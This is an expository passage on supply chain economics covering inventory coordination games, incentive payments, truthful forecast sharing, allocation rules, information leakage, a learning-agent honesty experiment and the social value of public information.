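A constructed example, calculated with the formulas in Cachon's chapter, shows why. Customers are equally likely to buy any amount from 0 to 10 cases a week, including fractions. Each Monday the retailer orders what it sold the week before. The supplier ships what it can at once and the rest a week later, when its own new stock arrives. So the supplier's target is the most it can ship on a Monday, and the retailer's target is what it has on the shelf after a full delivery. Storing a case for a week costs $0.50 at the supplier and $1 at the retailer. Each case owed to a customer at the end of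 the week costs the two firms $10 in total, and the table shows the results of splitting that $10 in different ways.

| Split of the $10 shortage cost | Supplier's target | Retailer's target | Chain's weekly cost | Excess over best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, whatever the split | 7.0 | 9.5 | $6.15 | – |
| $5 each | 7.3 | 8.7 | $6.48 | 5% |
| Supplier $1, retailer $9 | 2.0 | 13.5 | $7.07 | 15% |
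| Supplier $9, retailer $1 | 9.1 | 5.0 | $15.82 | 157% |

Under the best plan, the supplier that pays only $1 spends an average of 35 cents a week storing the last case in its warehouse, since the case isn't always there all week. That case also adds 24 cents to the retailer's storage bill, because deliveries are fuller, and cuts the cost of shortages by 59 cents, so the chain breaks even on it. But the supplier pays only a tenth of the shortage cost. It would be spending 35 cents to save itself 6, so it cuts its stock instead.

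The retailer protects itself by raising its target. Shortages then become rarer, which gives the supplier even less reason to hold stock. The supplier's target settles at 2.0 cases and the retailer's at 13.5. Compared with the best plan, the supplier pays $0.25 a week instead of $1.30, and the retailer pays $6.82 instead of $4.86.

Sharing sales data would change nothing here, because the supplier already knows how demand behaves and every order it receives equals last week's sales. There is also no bullwhip effect to remove, because with fixed targets the amplification ratio is 1 at each stage in every row of the table, including the row where the chain costs more than twice what it should.

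### From a fraction of a percent to more than double

In the example, the loss is greatest when the retailer bears little of the shortage cost. The retailer then stocks 5 cases, just enough for an average week. The supplier pays $9 for every case a customer is waiting for, but it can't serve customers itself. It can only make sure that the retailer's orders arrive in full. Cachon notes that a supplier in this position may hold so much stock that the chain as a whole has too much, even though the retailer has too little.

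A supplier that bears little of the cost does less damage here, because the retailer can hold extra stock to make up for unreliable deliveries. This is still wasteful, since a case costs twice as much to store in the shop.

Cachon and Zipkin found a similar pattern in their numerical study. When the two firms' shortage costs were equal, competition raised the chain's cost by a median of 5%, and by no more than 8% in 95% of cases. Losses were very large in some cases where one firm's shortage cost was at least nine times the other's. Even then, a supplier with a low shortage cost does limited harm if its storage is nearly as expensive as the retailer's or its own supplies arrive quickly, because the best plan for the chain would keep little stock at the supplier anyway.

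Cachon (1999), in *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Management in a Two-Echelon Supply Chain*, reached the same conclusion for chains where customers won't wait and the shop loses the sale when it runs out. But the result depends on the shape of the chain. With one supplier and several retailers, there can be more than one equilibrium, and Cachon's chapter reports that the best plan can be one of them, so self-interest is likely but not certain to make a chain inefficient.

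### When the supplier watches the whole chain

A supplier can manage either its local stock or its echelon stock. Local stock is what the supplier has on hand and on order, minus what it owes the retailer. Echelon stock also includes everything further downstream, minus what customers are owed. To track echelon stock, the supplier has to know what customers are buying as well as what the retailer is ordering.

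If everyone wants to minimise the chain's total cost, basing decisions on echelon stock instead of local stock can't raise the lowest achievable cost. Chen explains that any policy based on local stock can be rewritten as one based on echelon stock, so a planner who switches keeps all the old options and gains new ones. The average saving of 1.75% from centralised demand information, mentioned earlier, is the difference in cost between the best policy of each kind.

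This reasoning fails for self-interested firms. Cachon and Zipkin analysed two games, one in which the firms commit to tracking local stock and one in which they commit to tracking echelon stock, and the games have different equilibria.

In the constructed example, both firms pay more when the supplier sets a target for the stock in the whole chain instead of only its own warehouse. The supplier again pays $1 of the shortage cost. If the retailer raises its own target by one case, the supplier keeps one case fewer, because its target for the total hasn't changed. The retailer can only move stock from the warehouse to the shop, where storage is more expensive, so it lowers its target from 13.5 cases to 9.0. The supplier keeps 4.3 cases instead of 2.0, but this doesn't make up for the retailer's cut. The chain's weekly cost rises from $7.07 to $8.51, which is 38% above the best plan.

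The harm comes from the supplier committing to a rule that reacts to the retailer's stock, not from seeing that stock. When the shortage cost is split equally, echelon tracking again does worse, with an 11% loss instead of 5%. These results are from one example, so they don't show which kind of tracking is generally better.

Shared stock data can also help self-interested firms. *Competition, Cooperation, and Information Sharing in a Two-Echelon Assembly System* examines suppliers whose parts go into the same product. Their equilibrium is never the best plan, but the loss shrinks when they can see each other's stock. This is probably because a part is useless until the others arrive, so a supplier gains little by rushing to restock while another has run out.

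### Payments that restore the best plan

Cachon and Zipkin's remedy is a contract under which the firms pay each other fixed rates per case of retailer stock, retailer backlog and supplier backlog. These transfer payments are linear, so doubling the number of cases doubles the payment. The rates make the best plan a Nash equilibrium, meaning each firm minimises its own cost by following its part of the plan if the other firm does the same.

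In the example, two payments are enough when the supplier bears $1 of the shortage cost. The supplier pays the retailer 10 cents a week for each case on the retailer's shelf and $1.04 a week for each case it owes the retailer.

The 10 cents corrects the retailer's decision. Previously, the retailer paid all of its storage cost but only nine-tenths of the shortage cost, so it stocked too little for any given supplier target. Now it pays nine-tenths of both, so the retailer's own stock target that is cheapest for the chain is also cheapest for the retailer.

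The $1.04 payment corrects the supplier's stocking decision. Under the best plan, the supplier has too little to fill the retailer's order on about 30% of Mondays. Storing one more case saves it about 31 cents a week in late-delivery payments and almost 4 cents in its one-tenth share of the retailer's storage and shortage costs. These savings equal the 35 cents it costs to store the case, so the supplier stops at 7.0 cases, the best level for the whole chain.

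These payments alone would raise the supplier's weekly cost by $1.94 from the old equilibrium and lower the retailer's by $2.85. Because the chain as a whole saves money, the firms can share the gain through a flat fee, which doesn't depend on their stock and so doesn't affect how much they hold. If the retailer pays the supplier $2.40 a week, each ends up about 45 cents a week better off.

The contract itself requires information. The firms can set the $1.04 rate only after working out the best plan, because the rate depends on how often the supplier would run short under that plan. Cachon also points out that the supplier can't check what it owes without an information system to verify the retailer's stock and backlog. The firms use these data to calculate the payment, but neither uses the other's stock to decide its weekly order.

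Other contracts cover different shared costs. *Achieving Coordination in Non-Cooperative Joint Replenishment Games* (2025) studies retailers that share replenishment costs and each choose how often to reorder. Under one rule for dividing the costs, the best equilibrium for every retailer is close to the central plan, because each retailer reorders either as often as the plan requires or exactly half as often.

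### Good decisions from local information

If payments can make firms act in the chain's interest, managers may not need to see much beyond their own stock. Two schemes from 1999 achieve this for a company whose warehouse and shops have different managers, so that the warehouse manager may have no direct interest in whether the shops have the product in stock.

If the shop manager in the constructed example bore the entire $10, the warehouse manager would pay only for storage and would minimise that cost by keeping the warehouse empty. The shop manager would raise the target to 15.7 cases, and the company would pay $7.16 a week, 16% more than necessary.

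Fangruo Chen's solution, from his 1999 paper on decentralised chains with information delays, is to judge the shop manager on hypothetical stock. In the two-stage version in Cachon's chapter, the company's accountants record what the shop would have had if the warehouse had always delivered in full. They charge the shop manager for this stock, which Chen calls "accounting inventory", and for any accounting backlog. The warehouse manager receives those charges and pays all the actual costs of both stages.

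Suppose the shop's target is 9.5 cases, the warehouse delivers 2 cases too few, and customers order 9. The shop has only 7.5 cases, so it owes customers 1.5, which costs $15. In the accounts, the shop has 9.5 cases and ends the week with half a case left over. The shop manager therefore pays the charge for half a case of stock, and the warehouse manager pays the $15.

The charges must also lead the shop manager to choose the right target. In the example, the company can charge $0.50 a week for each accounting case in stock and $10.50 for each accounting case owed to customers. The first figure is the difference between storing a case in the shop and storing it in the warehouse. The second is the shortage cost plus the cost of storing a case in the warehouse. A manager who faces these charges raises the target until the chance of covering a week's sales is

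10.50 / (10.50 + 0.50) = 95.5%

With sales spread evenly between 0 and 10 cases, that gives a target of 9.5, as in the best plan. The shop manager can find this target knowing only how the shop's own sales behave. The warehouse manager can't influence the charges received from the shop, so can save money only by lowering the company's actual costs, and the cheapest warehouse target is 7.0. Doubling both charges would shift costs from the warehouse to the shop without changing either decision.

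Lee and Whang (1999), in *Decentralized Multi-Echelon Supply Chains*, wanted a scheme in which the managers' charges add up to the company's real costs, each manager's best choice is also best for the company, and each manager can make that choice from local information. Their scheme achieves this for a particular type of chain by combining internal prices, consignment, reimbursement for shortages and an extra penalty for backlog at the stage that serves customers. In Cachon's two-stage version, the warehouse compensates the shop for the expected cost of each short delivery, while under Chen's scheme it pays the actual cost. Cachon shows that the two arrangements are otherwise essentially equivalent, and the difference doesn't matter to managers who care only about their average cost.

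### What someone still has to know

The accounting charges in the example depend only on storage and shortage costs, so the company's head office could set them without knowing how demand behaves or what the best targets are. Setting Cachon and Zipkin's late-delivery payment, however, requires knowing the best plan in advance.

But the warehouse manager who bears the remaining costs still has to work out how warehouse stock affects shortages in the shop, which requires understanding demand and costs at both stages. *Responsibility Tokens in Supply Chain Management* (Porteus, 2000) makes this requirement explicit for a variant of Lee and Whang's scheme. When a supplier can't fill an order, it issues a token for each missing case, and the buyer treats the token as stock. If the buyer uses a token to serve a customer, the supplier pays the full shortage cost until it delivers a real case. The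 system's administrator doesn't need to know how to run the chain, but the player furthest upstream must know how to run it optimally.

A central computer would also have to monitor stock and shipments and carry out the payments. So the company still collects much the same data as under full visibility, but each manager has less to look at and interpret. This may help human managers, since the experiments found that people often misuse the information they see. But the schemes assume that managers find the cheapest target for the charges they face, and most beer-game players fell well short of that.

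The charges also have to reflect the firms' true costs. A single company's accountants may know these costs, but a separate firm may have reason to misstate them. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) proposes payments between a retailer and its vendors under which each firm does best by reporting truthfully.

A market can sometimes make it unnecessary to share private information. Cachon describes a supplier whose output is uncertain and who sells to two retailers, each of which learns its own demand just before buying. Suppose the first retailer earns $3 times the square root of the quantity it receives, the second earns $4 times the square root, and the supplier has 100 units. At a price of 25 cents per unit, the first wants 36 units and the second wants 64, which uses up the supply and earns the most in total. The supplier only has to commit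 to selling at whatever price clears the market, without knowing either retailer's demand. This works if the retailers take the price as given, although with only two buyers, each might try to push it down by asking for less.

### When orders no longer reveal demand

Local information is enough in these inventory schemes partly because demand is independent from week to week. Constant targets therefore remain best even in Chen's 1999 model, where orders take time to pass upstream. If high sales this week predict high sales next week, the best targets change and orders no longer match demand. Cachon reports Watson's 2002 warning that, under accounting inventory or linear transfer payments, each stage would then have to forecast the orders of the stage below it, which gets harder further upstream. Watson instead rewards each stage for how it manages its echelon stock, so it needs to follow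 only customer demand. *Decentralized Serial Supply Chains Subject to Order Delays and Information Distortion* likewise combines real-time sales data for every stage with performance measures based on echelon stock, and finds that this reduces the harm done when managers concentrate on filling the next stage's orders.

Information and payments therefore solve different problems. A supplier that pays a tenth of the shortage cost will hold too little stock however much data the shop shares, because better data only help it find the stock target that minimises its own costs. A manager who bears the chain's costs wants the best plan for the chain. That manager can carry out the plan using orders alone while demand is stable, but may need sales data when demand is unstable.

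## Will self-interested agents share information, and will they tell the truth?

A manufacturer that buys a part from a single supplier usually knows more than the supplier about how well its product will sell. It also has a reason to exaggerate expected demand, because the supplier has to build and pay for capacity before customers place their orders. The manufacturer loses sales if the supplier builds too little capacity, but loses nothing if the supplier builds too much.

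### Why cheap talk fails

Özer, Zheng and Chen tested this conflict in an experiment in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011). Leider, Keppler and colleagues repeated one version of it in *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”* (2023). In that version, the supplier pays $60 for each unit of capacity and sells each unit to the manufacturer for $75, and the manufacturer resells it for $100. Demand is a forecast, equally likely to be anything from 100 to 400, plus a random shock between −75 and 75. Only the manufacturer sees the forecast, and neither firm can foresee the shock. The manufacturer reports a forecast to the supplier, the supplier sets its capacity, and the manufacturer then buys enough to meet demand, up to that capacity.

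An extra unit of capacity costs the supplier $60 and brings in $75 if customers need it, so the supplier should add a unit only if the chance that customers will need it is at least 80%. If it knew the forecast was 200, it would build 155 units. The manufacturer would prefer 275, which would cover the highest possible demand.

The report is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to send, is not binding and cannot be verified. If suppliers believed such reports, a manufacturer would claim 400 whether its forecast was 100, 200 or 350. The supplier can learn nothing from a report that would be the same whatever the forecast, so in the standard model it ignores the report and builds 159 units every time, which is the best it can do knowing only the general pattern of demand.

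The table gives the average profits per round that these figures imply.

| Basis for the supplier's capacity | Capacity | Supplier's profit | Manufacturer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pattern of demand only | 159 | $1,717 | $3,755 | $5,472 |
| True forecast | Forecast − 45 | $2,850 | $5,050 | $7,900 |
| True forecast, maximising the total | Forecast − 15 | $2,625 | $5,575 | $8,200 |

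Both firms would earn much more if the supplier could rely on the manufacturer's report, so the manufacturer's incentive to lie hurts the manufacturer too. The last $300 of the loss would remain even with full information, because the supplier pays for all the capacity but receives only three-quarters of the revenue.

### Backing a forecast with money

A manufacturer can make its forecast credible by offering a contract that it would regret if the forecast were false. Cachon and Lariviere (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, analysed such contracts for a manufacturer that knows whether its market is large or small and a supplier that doesn't. The manufacturer offers a contract, and the supplier draws its own conclusion about the market and builds capacity. As Chen explains, the contract identifies a large market only if a manufacturer with a small one would not want to copy it:

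profit from copying the contract and being believed ≤ best profit from admitting that the market is small

A purchase commitment can satisfy this condition. In an example with the experiment's prices and a forecast of either 200 or 300, the supplier builds 155 units if it believes the forecast is 200 and 255 if it believes it is 300. If the true forecast is 200 but the supplier believes it is 300, the manufacturer would sell about 47 more units on average, which is worth $1,167.

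The supplier can believe a claimed forecast of 300 if anyone who makes that claim must agree to pay for at least 200 units. A manufacturer whose true forecast is 300 loses nothing by agreeing, because its demand never falls below 225. If its true forecast is 200, demand can be as low as 125, and the manufacturer would pay for an average of 19 units it couldn't sell. That would cost $1,406, which is more than it would earn by lying.

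Credibility costs more when the possible forecasts are closer together. If they are 200 and 220, a manufacturer forecasting 220 has to commit to 164 units to be believed, and expects to lose about $90 on units it can't sell. The commitment is still worthwhile because being believed earns it $433. The contracts described earlier, under which a forecast gradually becomes binding, also use commitment to make forecasts credible.

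Cachon and Lariviere consider suppliers that have little choice over capacity once they accept a contract, and suppliers that keep considerable freedom. The second kind is harder for the manufacturer, which can't simply write the capacity into the contract and has to give the supplier an incentive to build it.

Sometimes the supplier has the information, as when a manufacturer wants a retailer to stock a new product and the retailer doubts that it will sell. Chen reviews a 1992 model by Chu in which the manufacturer credibly signals its confidence by advertising heavily and charging a high wholesale price. Alternatively, the retailer can demand an up-front fee that only the maker of a strong product could afford. The fee moves money between the firms, while signalling can waste it, but signalling can still leave the two firms better off overall if the advertising is effective enough.

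### Inflated orders and honest ones

Retailers can also exaggerate their needs by ordering too much when stock is scarce, as Hewlett-Packard's resellers seem to have done. Whether this helps them depends on how the supplier divides its stock.

Suppose a supplier has 90 units and three retailers want 20, 40 and 60. If the supplier fills the same fraction of every order, honest retailers get 15, 30 and 45. If the third retailer doubles its order to 120, it gets the 60 units it wants and leaves the others with 10 and 20. The others can respond by inflating their own orders. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that there may be no equilibrium, in which case a retailer can justify any order above its needs.

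Uniform allocation removes retailers' incentive to inflate their orders. The supplier offers everyone an equal share and divides whatever the smaller retailers don't want among the rest. The three retailers here get 20, 35 and 35, and the third would still get 35 if it ordered 1,000. In the only equilibrium, each retailer orders the amount it wants.

People follow this logic only partly. ZLC, a logistics research centre in Spain, reports experiments at two Dutch universities in which participants ordered their true demand 45% of the time under uniform allocation, but less than 10% of the time under either the proportional rule or a linear one. Exaggerations were also significantly smaller under uniform allocation.

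Cachon and Lariviere (1999) showed in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that switching to an allocation rule that induces truth-telling can reduce the profits of the supplier, the whole chain and even the retailers. A retailer that wants 40 units might order 60 in case its rival orders a lot. If the rival turns out to want little, the retailer receives all 60 and has to pay for them. The supplier therefore sells more than it would if orders were honest, and has a reason to build more capacity. If honest orders reduce its sales, it may build less, and retailers will then run short when they all need stock at once. Uniform allocation also takes no account of which retailer could make the best use of an extra unit.

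### How much people exaggerate, and how much others believe

Özer, Zheng and Chen ran their forecasting experiment in four versions, combining high or low capacity costs with high or low demand uncertainty. In all four, manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers who received higher reports built more capacity, although standard theory predicts neither result.

Leider and colleagues chose to replicate the version with the weakest original effect, which combined high costs with high uncertainty. In the original, only eight participants played this version, for 100 rounds. The replication had 44 participants at the University of Michigan and 46 at Cornell, who played 30 rounds each because the pandemic made three-hour sessions impractical. A computer matched people anonymously with a new partner every round and assigned the roles at random.

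The relationship held at both sites. Each extra unit in the forecast raised the report by an average of 0.75 units at Michigan and 0.72 at Cornell. Each extra unit in the report raised capacity by 0.59 units at Michigan and 0.61 at Cornell. All four effects were significant (p < 0.001), including when the analysis allowed for repeated decisions by the same person. The next table shows what the fitted equations for Cornell imply.

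| True forecast | Average report | Average capacity | Best capacity if the supplier knew the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 156 | 55 |
| 250 | 287 | 222 | 205 |
| 400 | 395 | 287 | 355 |

Manufacturers with poor forecasts exaggerated most, and those with the best forecasts couldn't plausibly exaggerate. Capacity rose by about 0.44 units for each extra unit in the forecast, compared with 1 if communication were perfect and 0 if reports were useless. Suppliers couldn't correct for the exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount, because people exaggerated to different degrees. The regression results imply that the true forecast explains only about half of the variation in reports.

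This partial honesty helps both firms. If everyone had followed the Cornell averages exactly, the supplier would have earned about $2,200 a round and the manufacturer about $5,200, compared with $1,717 and $3,755 when reports carry no information. Actual decisions varied around these averages, so profits were probably lower.

Fear of retaliation can't explain the honesty, since nobody could recognise a partner who had lied to them. Some people apparently dislike lying, or dislike telling large lies, even when lying would earn them more. A contract is therefore less necessary than the standard model implies, at least among students playing for modest sums. It is harder to establish whether companies behave the same way, because outsiders rarely see what a buyer really expected.

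### Broken forecasts in the chip industry

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) came close, using the records of one of the largest chip makers and its 78 equipment suppliers. A machine cost about $1.4 million on average and had only one possible supplier. The chip maker announced its needs two years or more ahead in "soft orders", which it could change or cancel freely. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before the delivery date. Building a machine took longer than that, so a supplier could deliver on time only if it started work while the order was still soft.

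Each side could therefore exploit the other. The chip maker could place more soft orders than it needed to make sure it got machines, and the supplier could wait for a firm order to avoid being left with an unwanted machine. A single transaction is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by protecting itself whatever the other does, although both would gain if the chip maker forecast honestly and the supplier believed it. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can escape the dilemma by cooperating with partners who have cooperated and punishing those who haven't.

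The records cover 3,031 soft orders from September 1999 to July 2001, of which only 53.2% became firm orders. Suppliers delivered later to the chip maker when it had been unreliable. Delivery took about a quarter of a month longer for each month the chip maker had moved that order's delivery date. It also took 0.16 months longer for each extra month, on average, that the chip maker had moved the dates of its other recent orders with the same supplier.

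Cancellations also slowed deliveries, especially when the industry was busy. Terwiesch and colleagues' estimates of the delay in days are hard to reconcile with one another, but their model's coefficients are clear. A rise of ten percentage points in the recent cancellation rate reduced the chance that an outstanding machine would arrive in any given period by about 5% when industry demand was weak, and by about 25% when it was strong. A busy supplier has more reason to be wary, because it turns away other work when it reserves capacity for an order that never comes.

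The chip maker, in turn, cancelled more orders from suppliers that had delivered late. In the kind of model Terwiesch and colleagues use, their coefficient of 0.190 implies that a month of past lateness raised the probability of cancellation by about five percentage points at the average cancellation rate. They report a rise of 19 points for one week of lateness, but they seem to have misread the coefficient, and they measured lateness in months.

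They interpret the pattern as tit for tat, which fits the records, but the records don't show why buyers and suppliers acted as they did. A buyer may cancel a late machine because it no longer needs it. It may also have forecast honestly and then cancelled because demand for chips collapsed, as it did in 2001. Suppliers may not be able to tell an honest change of plan from a dishonest forecast either. They delivered later after buyers changed dates as well as after they cancelled, although honest buyers also change their plans.

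In a companion study, *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues used the times when suppliers started work to infer how they weighed the risks. The suppliers acted as if a cancellation cost them about twice as much as a delay, and holding a finished machine about three times as much as a delay. They therefore started late, which defeated much of the purpose of sending them forecasts early.

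### When the listener sets the price

A retailer may also refuse to share data because the supplier will use them to raise its price when demand is strong. Suppose the retail price in dollars is *A* minus the number of units on sale, where *A* is 10 or 14 with equal probability and only the retailer knows which. Without the data, a manufacturer with no production costs charges the retailer $6 a unit. If it knows *A*, it charges $5 when demand is weak and $7 when demand is strong. The retailer then saves on its small orders but pays more on its large ones, so its average profit falls from $10.00 to $9.25. The manufacturer's average profit rises from $18.00 to $18.50, which is not enough to cover the retailer's loss.

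Whether a firm inflates or deflates its demand forecast depends on what the listener controls. A manufacturer that wants capacity from its supplier overstates demand, and a retailer that wants a low wholesale price understates it.

A second reason for retailers to withhold information is that it can help their competitors. *Information Leakage in Supply Chains*, by Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang, describes the case of Newbury Comics, a small American music chain that was good at spotting hits early. It shared its sales data with SoundScan, a tracking company. A distributor that managed the shelves of Wal-Mart and other large retailers used SoundScan's data to decide what to stock. When Newbury Comics realised that it was helping its competitors, it stopped sharing its data.

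To see the cost of such a leak, suppose two retailers sell the same product and there is no wholesale price. Each unit sells for *A* minus the total number of units on sale, and *A* is now 9 or 15. If only one retailer knows *A*, its rival always orders 4 units, and the informed retailer earns $18.25 on average. If the rival also learns *A*, it orders 3 units when demand is weak and 5 when demand is strong. The first retailer's average earnings then fall to $17.00, because it loses more when demand is strong than it gains when demand is weak.

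Li (2002), in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition*, combined the two effects in a model of one manufacturer and several retailers, each of which chooses how much to sell. Each retailer gets its own imperfect estimate of demand and decides whether to share it before seeing it. The manufacturer passes whatever it receives to every retailer. The manufacturer gains from each retailer that shares, but every retailer loses by sharing, so in the only equilibrium no retailer shares.

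The manufacturer can sometimes buy the data. By Kong and colleagues' account of the model, paying everyone to share can leave all the firms better off if

*s* ≤ (*n* − 2)(*n* + 1) / 2

where *n* is the number of retailers and *s* is the variance of the error in each retailer's estimate, divided by the variance of demand. With two retailers this is impossible unless their estimates are perfect. With three, *s* can be as high as 2, and with ten it can be as high as 44. But sharing by everyone leaves consumers worse off, and society as a whole.

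Leakage has the opposite effect on cost data. A retailer with low costs benefits if its rivals find out, because they will expect it to sell a lot and will order less themselves. Li found that leakage encourages retailers to share their costs, although the fear of a higher wholesale price still discourages them.

A retailer that withholds its data can still reveal what it expects through its orders. Kong and colleagues describe a 2009 model by Anand and Goyal in which an established retailer knows demand and orders first, and a newcomer orders second. The wholesale price is fixed, so the manufacturer only wants larger orders, and it always tells the newcomer what the established retailer ordered. The established retailer wants the newcomer to think demand is weak, so it can order less than it needs when demand is strong. When demand really is weak, it can order so little that the newcomer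 couldn't suspect it of hiding strong demand.

Suppose the retail price exceeds the wholesale price by 12 minus total sales when demand is strong and by 6 minus total sales when it is weak. In the equilibrium where orders reveal demand, the established retailer orders 6 units when demand is strong and 2.3 when it is weak. If the newcomer already knew that demand was weak, the retailer would order 3. The lower order makes the information credible, but the retailer sells less, and the orders the manufacturer sees understate weak demand.

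### What a promise of confidentiality can do

Even if a manufacturer promises not to pass on what it learns, retailers may infer some of it from the wholesale price, since a high price suggests that the manufacturer has heard good news. Li and Zhang (2008), whose model Kong and colleagues review, showed that this inference can benefit the retailers when they compete by setting prices.

If the manufacturer raises its wholesale price, retailers conclude that demand is strong and raise their own margins. Customers then buy less, which hurts the manufacturer. The manufacturer anticipates this, so it charges less than it would if everyone had the demand data. The retailers gain from the lower price, and the chain sells more.

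If retailers compete intensely enough, there are two possible equilibria, one in which all of them share their data and one in which none do. Sharing leaves everyone better off. The retailers will share voluntarily if their estimates are also rather inaccurate, but otherwise the manufacturer may have to pay them to do so. No retailer gains by lying if the others are honest, and the chain as a whole earns as much as it can.

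Whichever retailers share their data, the manufacturer would earn more by passing all of it on. But no retailer would share on those terms, and the manufacturer earns more with confidential data than with no data. It therefore does best to sign a binding confidentiality agreement.

The result does not hold in Li's original setting, where retailers choose quantities. A high wholesale price still signals strong demand, but retailers respond by ordering more. This tempts the manufacturer to charge more, and confidentiality makes the retailers' problem worse. For this case, Jain, Seshadri and Sohoni (2011), also reviewed by Kong and colleagues, propose that the manufacturer give a discount to any retailer that reports strong demand, which offsets the retailer's reason to understate it.

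These remedies all change what a firm gains by sharing. *Competition and Cooperation in a Two-Stage Supply Chain with Demand Forecasts* similarly concludes that when a supplier and a retailer each have their own forecasts, sharing them can hurt either firm, or the two combined, unless a payment between them aligns their interests.

### A learned factory that can lie

Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, tested honesty between two software agents, a factory and a retailer. Using separate neural networks, each learned by trial and error how to order over 60,000 simulated days. In different versions of the experiment, the factory told the retailer its true stock, gave a false figure chosen at random between zero and its storage limit, or said nothing. Deliveries were immediate, and customers bought about 2 units a day in the low-demand setting and 10 in the high-demand one.

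Each agent's reward was its revenue minus its costs, including a heavy charge for running out of stock. The retailer bought and sold at $6 a unit, so it was almost certain to lose money. Under the selfish scheme, each agent's reward depended only on its own result. Under a second scheme, each agent was also penalised when its partner ran out of stock, and Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores to make the two schemes comparable. The table gives averages over ten runs.

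| Setting | Score | Silence | Truth | Random figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, selfish | Factory | 43 | 72 | −6 |
| | Retailer | −95 | −191 | −139 |
| | Total | −52 | −119 | −145 |
| Low demand, added penalty | Factory | 5 | 110 | −10 |
| | Retailer | 3 | −88 | −135 |
| | Total | 8 | 22 | −145 |
| High demand, selfish | Total | 1,323 | 1,317 | 1,335 |
| High demand, added penalty | Total | 1,262 | 1,195 | 1,312 |

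Wang and colleagues conclude that telling the truth is the best policy when demand is low, raising the factory's score by 158% and the retailer's by 7.5%. These percentages compare telling the truth under the added penalty with staying silent under selfish rewards, so they mix the effect of honesty with the effect of the penalty. When the penalty applies in both cases, telling the truth raises the factory's score from 5 to 110 but lowers the retailer's from 3 to −88. The total improves by only 14 points, whereas adding the penalty while the agents stayed silent had already improved it by 60.

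Telling the retailer the truth about the factory's stock therefore helped the factory and hurt the retailer under both reward schemes. With selfish rewards, a retailer that knew the factory's stock kept an average of 5.5 units in stock instead of 9, and ran out about three times as often. A self-interested factory would want to tell the truth in this case.

The results for the random figure are a reason for caution about all these comparisons. The figure is unrelated to the factory's real stock, so a retailer with enough training should learn to ignore it and do as well as under silence. Yet at low demand the total was 93 points lower than under silence with selfish rewards, and 153 points lower with the penalty. Both gaps are larger than the corresponding gap between truth and silence. A lack of information can't explain them, because silence provides no information either. The random input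 may have made learning harder, or the runs may have varied a lot, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much they varied.

For the same reason, the high-demand results are weak evidence that lying helps. The random figure gave the highest total under both reward schemes, but with selfish rewards the total was only 0.9% higher than when the factory shared nothing. The factory had no control over the number it sent, whereas a strategic liar would choose a number to influence the retailer's order, for example by pretending to be short of stock so that the retailer buys early.

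In another version, the factory could choose each day to tell the truth, say nothing or send a random figure. With selfish rewards and low demand, it told the truth 29% of the time, said nothing 31% of the time and sent a random figure 40% of the time, although always telling the truth would have earned it 72 instead of 46. Wang and colleagues compare this to the "madman strategy" of unsettling an opponent with erratic behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the factory never learned which option earned it the most.

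## Can accurate information make a group worse off?

A truthful forecast that everyone understands can still harm a group if its members care about what the others will do. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed this with a model of how markets respond to public announcements, such as those of central banks. The model builds on Keynes's comparison of financial markets to a beauty contest in which people try to guess one another's choices.

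### Why people lean on a shared signal

In the model, a very large number of agents each choose a number. Each agent wants to be close to an unknown state, such as the true value of an asset, and also close to the numbers the others choose. The second aim has weight *r*, between 0 and 1, and the first has weight 1 − *r*. Matching the others is a pure contest, so whatever one agent gains by it the others lose. The welfare of the group therefore depends only on how close its members come to the true state. Losses grow with the square of the distance, so each agent's best choice is

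action = (1 − *r*) × expected state + *r* × expected average action

Every agent sees the same public signal and a private signal of its own. The signals' errors are independent. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An agent who only wanted to estimate the state would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β).

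Now suppose all the others give the public signal a weight *w*. Their private errors cancel out across a large group, so their average action is *w* times the public signal plus (1 − *w*) times the true state. Putting this into the rule above gives

action = (1 − *rw*) × expected state + *rw* × public signal

The public signal now counts twice, as evidence about the state and as a guide to what the others will do. The private signal gets a weight of (1 − *rw*)β/(α + β). In equilibrium everyone uses the same weights, so this must equal 1 − *w*, and solving for *w* gives

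*w* = α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

This exceeds α/(α + β) whenever *r* is above zero. Agents behave as if their private signals were less precise than they are.

Suppose *r* is 0.75, both signals are equally precise, the public signal is 120 and an agent's private signal is 100. The agent's best estimate of the state is 110. It expects the others' private signals to average about 110 too, but they have also seen the public signal, so it expects their estimates to average 115. By the same reasoning, it expects them to expect everyone else's estimates to average 117.5, and each further step moves closer to 120. The agent chooses 116. Every agent has reasoned correctly, but they all give the public signal more weight than is best for the group.

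### When a better signal does harm

The group's average squared error in equilibrium is

[α + β(1 − *r*)²] / [α + β(1 − *r*)]²

A slightly more precise public signal increases this error if

α < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)β

At *r* = 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.25 × β, or β/8. The table shows the results for this *r* when private signals have a precision of 1.

| Precision of public signal | Weight that best estimates the state | Weight in equilibrium | Error with best weight | Error in equilibrium |
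|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

When the public signal has a precision of 1/8, its error variance is eight times that of a private signal, yet agents give it a third of the weight. Its error adds (1/3)² × 8 = 0.89 to the total and the private errors add (2/3)² = 0.44, so the group does a third worse than it would with no public signal. Even at a precision of 1/2, the group does only as well as it would without the signal.

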